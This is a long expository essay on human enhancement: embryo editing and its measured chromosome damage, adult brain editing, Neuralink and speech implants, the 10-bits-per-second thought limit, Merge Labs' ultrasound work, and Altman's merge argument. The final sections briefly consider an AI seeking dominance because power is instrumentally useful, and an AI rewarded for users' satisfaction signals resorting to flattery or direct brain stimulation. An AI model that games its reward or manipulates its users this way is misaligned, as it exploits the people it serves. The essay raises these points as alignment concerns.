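Even with the right genome, nobody yet knows how to turn a cultured human cell into a healthy baby. A cell's epigenomic state consists of chemical marks on its DNA and on the proteins the DNA winds around, which help determine which genes the cell uses. A skin cell and a neuron in the same person have almost identical DNA but different marks. Eggs and sperm have their own patterns of marks, which differ from each other at about a hundred genes, so the embryo uses only the mother's or only the father's copy of each of those genes. The body erases the old marks and adds new ones as it makes eggs and sperm. A stem cell in a dish has not gone through this process, and an embryo made from it would probably die or develop abnormally.

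Cloning illustrates the difficulty, since Dolly the sheep was the only live lamb from 277 eggs that scientists had combined with adult cells. tsvibt considers the epigenomic state the main bottleneck, ahead of predicting intelligence and building the genome. *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics* likewise predicts that strong methods will need a way to correct the marks. Chromosome selection might avoid much of the problem if the chromosomes came from natural eggs or sperm, which already have the right marks.

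Researchers have made the whole process work in mice, though inefficiently. In 2016 the Japanese biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues turned mouse skin cells into eggs and bred healthy pups from them. Only about 3.5% of the embryos became pups, compared with about 60% for natural eggs, and the method needed ovary tissue from mouse fetuses. In 2024 Mitinori Saitou's group at Kyoto University turned human stem cells into precursors of eggs and sperm, removed many of their old epigenetic marks, and multiplied them more than ten-billion-fold, but did not produce mature eggs or sperm.

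Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University took a different route in 2025. The researchers removed the nucleus from a donated human egg, inserted the nucleus of a skin cell, and induced the egg to discard about half of its 46 chromosomes. They made 82 eggs this way and fertilised them with sperm. About 9% developed into blastocysts after six days, the stage at which clinics usually transfer an embryo, and the team grew none of them further.

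The eggs discarded chromosomes at random, so they kept two copies of some and none of others. If every chromosome has an even chance of staying, the odds of keeping exactly one from each pair are about one in eight million. The skin cell's chromosomes also did not swap segments as they would in normal meiosis. The work might eventually help women who have no eggs, but it would not increase the number of embryos available for selection, because every artificial egg uses up a donated one.

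### Measured damage from editing

A fertilised egg already has the right epigenetic marks, so editing it directly avoids the epigenomic problem but risks damaging the DNA. Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University had earlier used CRISPR to cut a faulty gene, EYS, out of human embryos, hoping that each embryo would copy the healthy version from its other chromosome. Zimmer (2026) recounts in the *New York Times* that repair failed in about half of the embryos and that some lost the whole chromosome.

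Egli's laboratory then compared Cas9 with a base editor in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), targeting PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two haemoglobin genes. In 23 cells from embryos treated with Cas9, the team found 119 chromosome breaks, about two dozen of them at the target sites. Both target chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells from base-edited embryos.

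That June preprint found no large deletions after base editing. By the time *Nature* published the study in September, the team had found some, though far fewer than with Cas9, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli concluded that doctors could not currently edit embryos safely. A separate group at the University of Cambridge, which used base editing to study how embryos develop, also reports a much lower risk of chromosome errors than with Cas9. That group too says clinical use would need extensive safety testing.

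Unintended edits depended heavily on the guide. With the guide for the haemoglobin genes, Jerabek and colleagues found changes at 11 of 14 suspect sites elsewhere in the genome. The most common change appeared in about 37% of the DNA they read, almost as often as the intended edit. With the PCSK9 guide, they found only one such site, edited less than 1% of the time. Choosing guides carefully could evidently prevent much of this damage, but a plan with hundreds of edits would need hundreds of good guides. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a change elsewhere, 330 edits would cause about three unintended changes.

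Seven of the nine embryos that the team checked at the four-cell stage or later were also mosaic at PCSK9, meaning that their cells did not all have the same edits. The team had injected the editor after the egg had copied its chromosomes, so there were four copies of the gene to change instead of two. Injecting it before the copying begins might solve the problem. Until it is solved, the usual biopsy could easily mislead a clinic, because it takes cells from the future placenta, and their edits may differ from those in the cells that form the child.

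The way the editor was delivered also affected how far embryos developed. When the team injected RNA that the embryo would use to make the editor, none of 19 embryos developed beyond a few cells, but 8 of 25 reached the later stages when it injected the finished protein into fertilised eggs.

These results also show why direct editing is far from raising intelligence. With the protein, 61% of 77 cells had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9. If edits at other sites succeeded independently and at the same rate, only about 0.7% of cells would have both copies changed at ten sites, and practically none would at a hundred. Making many edits would require growing cells in a dish and keeping the few with all the intended changes, which would again raise the problem of the missing marks.

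### Correcting disease and raising intelligence

Companies now working on embryo editing mostly present it as a way to prevent inherited disease. Undark (2026) lists Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as the American start-ups that had shown interest in using it in pregnancies. Manhattan closed in March 2026 after what its co-founder Cathy Tie called a "co-founder conflict", and Tie immediately started another company, Origin Genomics. In its launch statement, Origin promises to correct severe inherited diseases, and to do research only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie also has wider plans, but these are medical too. She wants to offer a broad range of inherited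 therapies, including replacement of faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

Correcting a single-gene disease is a far smaller task than raising intelligence. Doctors know which DNA letter is wrong, one edit may be enough, and that edit can give the embryo the same version of the gene as most healthy people. But most couples at risk can avoid passing on the disease without editing, by testing their embryos and transferring a healthy one.

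Editing would mainly help couples with few or no healthy embryos. If each parent has one copy of a mutation, and a single copy is enough to cause disease, on average three out of four embryos will inherit the disease. *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis* cites an estimate that in Britain more than 120 testing cycles a year end with only one viable embryo. These couples are a small market, so companies that master editing will have a commercial reason to look for other uses.

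Common diseases are an obvious next step. Visscher and colleagues modelled what would happen if doctors could edit up to ten variants linked to each of five conditions, assuming that all the variants were causal. The predictions are lifetime risks for people with edited genomes:

| Condition | Without editing | With ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
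| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The largest reductions, for diabetes and heart disease, come from rare protective variants that most people lack. The reduction for depression is much smaller. Intelligence probably resembles depression, because nearly all the known variants have tiny effects, so ten edits would add perhaps one or two IQ points. The model gives little reason to expect that editing to prevent disease will soon lead to editing that produces genius, though the team thinks polygenic editing could eventually produce large changes in intelligence.

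The predictions also depend on correctly identifying which variants cause disease. If the two most important of the ten variants for heart disease turned out not to be causal, the risk would fall about tenfold instead of 32-fold. Visscher and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the necessary technology to take about 30 years. The geneticists Shai Carmi and Kevin Mitchell and the legal scholar Henry Greely responded in *Nature* that embryo editing against disease is "unsafe and unproven". Both sides agree that nobody should do it now, but they disagree about whether to take the forecast seriously. The critics have the stronger case for now because of the damage measured in 2026, but that damage does not rule out a forecast about what will be possible in 30 years.

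### Editing the adult brain

Some advocates would prefer to edit the brains of living adults, who can consent and do not need two decades to grow up. They would deliver editors to as many brain cells as possible and switch hundreds of variants to the versions associated with higher IQ. Researchers can already use base editing on brain disease in small animals. *A hit for base editing* discusses a treatment for a severe inherited epilepsy in mice, though that treatment corrects only one gene.

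Gene editors are hard to deliver to the brain's about 86 billion neurons because a barrier of tightly joined cells keeps out most large molecules in the blood. Viruses can carry editors across it, but they have little room for cargo, and the immune system may attack a second dose. Fatty particles can hold more, but most end up in the liver. Doctors also can't discard brain cells that editing damages, as a laboratory can with stem cells.

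tsvibt also expects each successful edit to do less. Many of the relevant genes do their work before birth or in childhood, when the brain is forming its connections, and changing them later may have no effect. Some periods of easy learning have passed, and the brain has already accumulated damage. tsvibt's optimistic ceiling is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. Even that looks high. If half of the variants' effect depended on early development and the editor reached half of the cells, edits worth 50 points in an embryo would be worth about 12 in an adult.

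## Neuralink and what brain implants can do

Brain implants also work on living adults, and fitting one doesn't require knowing which genes matter. Elon Musk founded the best-known implant company, Neuralink, in 2016, and hopes that its devices will eventually let people keep up with AI. So far they have let paralysed people move a cursor, write and speak through a computer, which are large gains for people who had lost those abilities. But nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent, and a faster connection to a computer probably wouldn't do that.

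### From a firing neuron to a word

Neurons signal by firing. A cell's voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second, and this pulse, known as a spike, travels along its fibre to other neurons. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the spike. Neuralink puts its electrodes on thin, flexible threads. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that a surgical robot inserts the threads into the brain, and that they connect to a unit in the skull called the N1. The N1 has 1,024 electrodes and sends out its data wirelessly.

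The raw signal from an electrode is a wavy line, much of it noise. Software filters the signal, records a spike each time the voltage crosses a threshold, and counts the spikes in each fraction of a second. A program called a decoder turns the counts into a command. For a cursor, the simplest decoder is a weighted sum, in which n₁ is the count at electrode 1 and w₁ is its weight:

horizontal speed = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

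A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. The user imagines moving a hand towards targets on a screen, and the software calculates the weights that best reproduce those movements. The formula is the same as for a polygenic score, with spikes in place of genetic variants. Newer decoders use neural networks instead.

Decoding speech takes more steps. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of California, Davis. Its user is a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed and can no longer speak clearly. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech movements. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely he is to be making each English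 sound. A language model then finds the most probable sentence from a vocabulary of over 125,000 words. If the network can't distinguish a "b" from a "p", the language model will still rate "I ate a pear" as more probable than "I ate a bear".

This is much narrower than mind reading, because the decoder works on attempts to move the mouth. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a problem with decoding earlier stages of thought. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are reading it, considering it, or deliberately not saying it. The system can't treat every such word as a message, so the user has to confirm what they meant. The man in Davis rates each sentence and can correct it by looking at buttons on the screen.

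### Writing to the brain

Electrodes can also write to the brain by passing a current that makes nearby neurons fire. Doctors already use such stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and Jiang cites an experiment in which artificial touch sensations helped a user control a robotic arm. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, points out that speech implants only read from the brain. Their users therefore get the computer's answer through their eyes and ears, like anyone else.

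Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out, because a pulse of current excites whichever cells are near the electrode, whatever their roles. Artificial vision shows how far stimulation is from delivering rich information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work, every patient with an electrode array in the eye was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business.

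Copying a skill into someone's brain would be harder still. In Jiang's example of a pianist, a pattern of activity from one player's brain would have to suit another player's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which develop together through practice. Stimulation might make practice more efficient, but it couldn't fully replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

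### Neuralink's results

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck, received Neuralink's first implant in 2024. The company had 21 participants by January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when American regulators let it begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven people took part in a British trial. The device remains experimental. Silverman notes that Neuralink has not said how many people will join the pivotal trial or how long it will last.

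The implants were unreliable at first. Only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working after many of the threads slipped out of his brain. In the second participant, about 400 electrodes, or 39%, were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the usual test, the user clicks on highlighted squares in a grid of N squares, and the score is

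bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

On a grid of 36 squares, each correct click counts as about 5.1 bits. The man in Davis, whose electrodes were in a speech area, scored 2.9 bits per second, equivalent to 34 correct clicks a minute with no mistakes. Three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second.

Neuralink's best users are much faster. According to company figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10, several Neuralink participants have beaten that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. These are the best performers' results, and an average across all participants would be a better guide to what a new patient can expect. Still, a paralysed person who can match the speed of an ordinary mouse has regained most of its function.

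In October 2026 Neuralink announced the first results from VOICE, its trial for people who can't speak clearly. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of the words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The Chinese report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper or said what kind of speaking test it used. Neuralink plans to enrol only six people in the trial, whose main purpose is to check safety over the first year, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *VOICE*.

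In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached a faster 78 words a minute, but with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words and about 25% of words wrong. A Stanford team reached 62 words a minute the same year, with 23.8% of words wrong on a larger vocabulary. Neuralink's system is far more accurate than either.

A comparison with Davis is less clear. When the man there repeated sentences from a screen, the system got over 99% of words right at 31 words a minute while he tried to voice them, and 96.5% at 50 words a minute while he mouthed them silently. Neuralink's accuracy of about 94% at 75 words a minute might continue this trade-off between speed and accuracy, so the figures don't show that its decoder is better.

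The Davis team also has much stronger evidence that its system is useful in everyday life, as 江流川 (2026) argues in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*. The man used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute while speaking. He rated 53% of sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13%, and most of the rest were nearly right. But a cable runs from his skull to a cart of computers, and his carers need about 20 minutes a day to set it up. Neuralink's wireless implant should be easier to live with, if it proves as durable.

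Neuralink has reportedly also built a prototype that passes imagined speech to Musk's AI assistant, Grok. This would spare users the effort of mouthing words, which matters to people with ALS because they tire easily. A healthy person could already do roughly the same thing by speaking into a microphone.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk wants implants to do much more than replace a microphone. In 2018 he said Neuralink's long-run purpose was to let people "be symbiotic with AI". The obstacle, he said, was that "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Arbaugh, reports that Musk still expects humans and machines to become one. In 2024 Musk predicted that implants would beat the existing record for cursor control "by orders of magnitude".

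The argument rests on two premises, that people have far more to tell a computer than their fingers can convey and that conveying it faster would let them keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reject the first premise and call it "the Musk illusion". They reviewed decades of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising cards.

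Their calculation for typing starts from an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. A fast typist who manages 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces 10 bits per second. The same conversion gives Neuralink's speech result as

75 words × 5 characters × 1 bit ÷ 60 seconds = 6.25 bits per second

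If the wrong words carry no information, the figure drops to about 5.9. The next table applies the conversion to other ways of communicating. The smartphone typing speed comes from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review that also gives a speed of 160 words a minute for natural conversation.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
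|---|---|---|
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3.0 |
| Davis implant, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Stanford implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Neuralink VOICE, first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |

A different estimate of the information in English would change the last column but not the ranking. Zheng and Meister also list a study of 17 languages that estimated speech at 39 bits per second, largely because it accounted less for how predictable words are in context. By that measure, Neuralink's participant would reach about 18 bits per second, still less than half the rate of ordinary speech.

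The cursor scores belong on a separate scale because the grid test treats every square as equally likely. At 10 bits per second on a 36-square grid, a user makes about two selections a second. If the squares held letters, that would be 23 words a minute without autocomplete, or about 2 bits of English per second.

For a healthy person, today's best speech implant would be worse than talking. Musk fairly complains that typing is slow, but anyone who can speak can already dictate. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest he use a telephone instead of an implant.

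Better implants will presumably match the speed of speech and may exceed it. Even then, people would gain little if they spend most of their time thinking. Suppose someone works with an AI system for an hour, spending ten minutes typing instructions and 50 reading, thinking and deciding. An instantaneous link from brain to computer would save the ten minutes and make the person 1.2 times as fast. People also rarely communicate as fast as they already can. The man with the Davis system produced two million words over the 3,800 hours it was on, or about nine a minute. He spent much of the remaining time on other things, including using his computer.

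### Could thought be faster than behaviour?

One objection is that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, and people may think much faster than their bodies can express. If so, an implant might read thoughts that no typing test could detect.

Blindfolded speedcubing provides some evidence against this. A player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing about 65 bits. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube, absorbing about 12 bits per second, and the rest turning it. If the hands were the bottleneck, looking should have taken far less time than turning the cube.

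An image can take many words to describe, which suggests that mental pictures hold a lot of information, but Zheng and Meister argue that people overestimate how much they have taken in. They consider an artist who drew a city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If the artist had correctly drawn 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, that would be 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits for each second of the flight.

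Neither example measures free thought, and Jiang considers the speed of any hidden stream of thought an open empirical question. But Musk's argument works only if that stream is hundreds or thousands of times faster than speech. The evidence can't rule out that it is two or five times faster, but that would not let anyone keep up with machines that exchange millions of bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the estimate covers only part of what the brain does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could run much faster. He and a colleague, J. Andrew Pruszynski, later developed this objection in a published comment. Xie and Alanwar (2026) accept the objection in *Where Should Language Sit in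 a Multimodal Model?* and use the 10-bit figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

Sauerbrei is probably right, and the point matters for designing robotic arms, which should respond to many small corrections that the user never thinks about. But it doesn't support Musk's argument, because working out a proof or a policy with an AI is deliberate thought.

Jiang expects better implants to detect unconscious signals of attention, fatigue and the brain's response to its own errors. An AI tutor might use these signals to detect confusion before the student does, and explain things better without the student having to say more. This seems a more promising use of extra bandwidth than faster dictation, though a government could use the same signals to monitor people.

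Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, defends high-capacity devices in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to extract a slow message from a noisy brain. Angle also says that experience is richer than decisions, and that reading about the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it.

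Both points are good reasons to build better implants for disabled people. They also imply that much of the extra capacity would go into making the same messages more accurate, or into restoring sensations. Paradromics' *Think Fast* says the company's device transfers more than 200 bits per second, but that figure describes the equipment. Nobody has shown a person using an implant to express ideas at anything like that rate.

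The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He may be too pessimistic, since nobody knows what causes the limit. Zheng and Meister attribute much of it to the brain pursuing one train of thought at a time, but they cannot explain why it does so. A device that changed how the brain works might conceivably relax the limit, but a faster connection to a computer would leave it in place.

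### A million connections

The input side offers even less room for improvement. Bostrom objected in *Superintelligence* that eyes and screens already deliver information faster than people can understand it. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, while people read at 28 to 45 bits per second and understand less if they go faster. The eye therefore has over 200,000 times the capacity that reading uses. An implant that sent text straight to the brain would still be limited by how fast people can understand it.

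tsvibt is equally doubtful about connecting brains to computers. Programmers don't know what a computer should do with signals from neurons to help someone think. A pocket calculator has an obvious job, but nobody can specify the calculation that would make a person a better philosopher.

Current implants also have far too few connections, by tsvibt's estimate. They have fewer than 10,000, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. That is about a thousand times as many as the N1 has, so Neuralink would have to double the number ten times. At one doubling every two years, this would take 20 years, about as long as a child with an edited genome would need to grow up. The million is a guess, though, and tsvibt gives no calculation for it.

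Electrodes also damage the tissue they enter. tsvibt says that current ones kill more neurons than they record from, so implanting millions would be unsafe. The number of dead neurons may not be the main difficulty, since a million electrodes that each killed ten would destroy 10 million, or about 0.01% of the brain's 86 billion. But the losses would fall in the areas the implant was meant to improve. Inserting electrodes can also tear blood vessels and cause inflammation, and scar tissue can weaken the signal.

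A patient who can't move or speak may reasonably accept these risks. A healthy person would risk a working brain for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated, which is why the start-up Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound instead of electrodes.

### Linking brains

tsvibt sees more potential in linking brain tissue to other brain tissue. Electrodes would read signals in one area and write them into another that has few natural connections to it. Nobody would have to write a program for thinking, because neurons already adjust to whatever inputs they receive and might learn to use the new ones.

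In support, tsvibt points out that long-range wiring makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's. This suggests that communication between distant areas matters for intelligence, and metal wires or optical fibres could carry signals faster than nerve fibres. But a larger brain needs proportionally more wiring to stay connected, so the difference may owe more to size than to intelligence.

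Results from surgery on the brain's largest natural link are also discouraging. About 200 million fibres join the two halves of the brain, and surgeons have sometimes cut them to treat severe epilepsy. The patients showed some strange divisions between what each half knew, but their IQ scores mostly changed little. If cutting 200 million connections affects test scores so little, adding one million might not do much either. Links between areas that have never communicated directly could behave differently, but only experiments could settle that.

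Learning might also work poorly across artificial links. Natural connections between neurons often carry signals in both directions, and the return signals help regulate the connection. As tsvibt acknowledges, electrodes would not pass on this feedback, which may be important for learning. Connecting a brain to neurons grown in a dish has the same problem and also requires growing tissue that can do useful thinking.

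Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, tsvibt estimates. If so, implants not much larger than today's could be enough. The two people could exchange signals without putting them into words, and perhaps share hunches that neither could explain.

Bostrom's doubt about downloading knowledge applies here, since each brain represents concepts in its own way. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which 100 people had between five and 13 measurably different concepts for common nouns such as "penguin". But they also cite evidence that a listener's brain activity comes to follow the speaker's during a story, and that speakers of English, Chinese and French show similar patterns when they hear the same story. Two linked brains might therefore learn to interpret each other, though probably only after long practice, much as children learn a language.

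Even a successful link between two people would have to improve on ordinary collaboration, which is hard to beat. Two people can already talk, at about 13 bits per second in each direction, draw diagrams, and share documents. tsvibt thinks the experiment is worth trying but sees no clear reason to expect a qualitative gain in solving philosophical problems. A fair test would compare the linked pair with two equally able colleagues in the same room.

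## Merge Labs and the argument that merging is the best case

Musk wants people to merge with AI to keep up with it, but OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in a short 2017 essay that they should merge to avoid conflict with it. In January 2026, he and five co-founders launched Merge Labs to connect people to AI. Its technology is at an early stage and may need decades. A more basic weakness in Altman's argument is that connecting two minds doesn't give them the same aims.

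### Altman's argument

The reasoning in Altman's *The Merge* (2017) runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI that is smarter than they are, and probably nothing can stop this.
2. People and AI will both want to be the dominant species.
3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Two species that want something only one can have will come into conflict.
5. If people merge with AI, they become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

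Altman concludes that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". In a 2016 interview quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he had said more starkly that without a merge, "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

Altman counts many things as merging. People could plug electrodes into their brains, or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thinks the process began years ago with phones, search engines and social media feeds. Friendship doesn't turn two parties into one agent, since friends keep their own plans. But if friendship is enough to prevent a conflict, it does so because each side cares about the other, which doesn't require electrodes.

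Altman's claim that AI will want to be dominant also needs more support than he gives it. An AI's aims come from its training, and an AI that didn't want to rule would not fight people for control. Altman could reply that power is useful for almost any ambitious aim, so an AI might seek dominance without valuing it for its own sake. That is a good reason to expect alignment to be difficult, but merging would help only if connecting people to AI made alignment easier.

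### Seeing the brain with sound

Merge Labs raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Its founders include three scientists, Mikhail Shapiro of the California Institute of Technology, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. They want to reach far more neurons than electrodes can, without pushing anything into brain tissue.

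An ultrasound scanner sends pulses of high-pitched sound into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. The sound can travel through many centimetres of brain, while electrodes detect only the neurons close to them. The finest detail in an ordinary ultrasound image is about one wavelength. Sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres per second, so at a frequency of 15.6 megahertz the wavelength is

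1,540 ÷ 15,600,000 ≈ 0.0001 metres

Norman gives the technique's resolution as 100 microns. A cube of the brain's outer layer that wide contains a few dozen neurons.

Ultrasound can't detect a neuron firing, so it detects the extra blood that flows in when active neurons make nearby vessels widen. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that blood volume begins to rise half a second to two seconds after a stimulus, peaks at about four to six seconds and takes 8 to 15 seconds to return to normal. However fast the scanner is, the method has an effective resolution of one to two seconds, long enough for a person to say three to five words.

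In the main demonstration so far, reported in *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, a team that included Norman and Shapiro used a 15.6-megahertz ultrasound probe to read two monkeys' intended movements. The animals controlled up to eight directions in real time, and the decoding stayed stable for more than a month, according to *Innovation focus in 2023*. A choice among eight directions conveys three bits, so a person who made one perfect choice every two seconds would manage 1.5 bits per second, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's fastest users.

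### Proteins that report on neurons

Merge Labs hopes to get a better signal by adding proteins that reveal each neuron's activity. It hasn't said which proteins, but Shapiro's laboratory has worked for years on gas vesicles, hollow protein shells about 100 nanometres across that help some microbes float. *Protein engineering* explains that they produce strong echoes because the air inside makes them less dense and easier to compress than tissue.

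In 2023 Shapiro's group described a gas vesicle whose shell becomes more flexible when calcium is present, which strengthens its echo. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so a neuron containing these vesicles should look brighter when active. *Therapeutic ultrasound* reports that the signal rose 4.7-fold in a test tube and by more than 170% in mammalian cells.

The sensor would also have to be fast. In September 2026, Shapiro's laboratory published another gas-vesicle sensor, for an enzyme that helps control many processes in cells. *Ultrasonic Reporter of Kinase Activity* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) showed that it worked in cultured human cells. But the purified sensor's signal took two to three hours to appear and 8 to 12 hours to reach full strength, because a protein that stiffens the shell came off slowly. This sensor wasn't designed to follow thoughts, and the calcium sensor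 works differently. Still, a sensor that took even two seconds to respond would be no faster than tracking changes in blood flow.

Neurons would have to make the vesicles themselves, so doctors would have to give them the genes to do it. Yang and colleagues used nine genes on two separate pieces of DNA, which may be too much for one virus to carry, as with editors for adult brains. If the genes had to travel in two viruses and each virus reached half of the neurons at random, only a quarter would get the full set. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 each, treating a million people would cost $300 billion.

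The skull is another obstacle, because it absorbs high-frequency sound. Sound at 1 megahertz gets through more easily, but its wavelength is about 1.5 millimetres, and a cube of brain tissue that wide contains roughly 100,000 neurons. In early 2025, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* concluded that good recordings of brain activity still required a window in the skull or an implant that lets sound through. Merge Labs' first device might therefore sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain. Fitting it would require surgery, but would do less damage than inserting electrodes.

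### Results since the launch

The industry tracker BCI.INTEL lists Merge Labs' device as preclinical, with no published human data. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, summarising a report in *Nature*, says the technology will take decades to develop.

Rivals have made some progress in imaging the brain through the skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull with the help of tiny bubbles in the blood. The image is impressive, but it shows anatomy, not activity. According to Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026), another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, was enrolling volunteers in October for its first human study of reading brain activity with ultrasound. The study is open to healthy adults and to people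 who already have certain skull implants.

Ultrasound can also write to the brain. Several beams meet at one point, where their pressure changes how often neurons fire. Zhang notes that nobody has yet combined this with ultrasound reading in a single system, even in animals. Writing may also be more dangerous than reading. In a 2025 experiment on four squirrel monkeys, repeated stimulation sessions of up to about 90 minutes caused neurons to degenerate, although the tissue hardly warmed. Imaging exposes the brain to far less sound, so this finding mainly applies to stimulation.

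### Kurzweil's version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted a merger for longer than Altman has, and he expects much more from it. R&D World reports that he forecasts a merger by 2045 and expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold". In a 2014 talk, he described using nanotechnology to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to a synthetic one in the cloud. He values merging more for growth than for peace with AI. "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he said in September 2026, when he became an adviser to the Californian start-up Subsense.

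Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and is testing parts of the system, partly in mice, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026). The cap it displayed at an event was a non-working mock-up. The company's first medical target is Parkinson's disease, and a consumer device would come later, according to *Subsense* (Chowdhry, 2026). In its announcement, Subsense (2026) calls this work "considerably earlier and more focused" than Kurzweil's vision.

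If intelligence expanded a millionfold and the biological brain stayed as it is, the brain would supply about a millionth of the total. The result would be a team on human terms only if that small part set the aims of the rest.

### Would a link create shared aims?

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head, come closer to having linked minds than any implant users. A bridge of tissue connects their brains, and they seem to share some sensations. In a 2011 profile in the *New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus reported that Krista liked ketchup but Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. The link apparently passed on the taste of ketchup but not the liking for it. The twins also have the same genes and upbringing, which a person and an AI would not.

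An AI that could read brain signals might learn much more precisely what its user wants. This would reduce misunderstandings, which are one cause of misaligned behaviour. But an AI could know what its user wants without aiming to provide it, and could use that knowledge to exploit them.

Strad, a newcomer to AI safety who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that making an AI part of a person would tie its motives to the person's. Engineers might try to do this by rewarding the AI whenever its user's brain showed signs of satisfaction. The reward would then favor whatever method best produced those signs, including flattery or direct brain stimulation.

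Altman's essay contains a milder example. He describes social media feeds as an early part of the merge and admits that he has "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do". He also says these algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. By his account, then, an early form of merger has often served companies' aims at the expense of users'.

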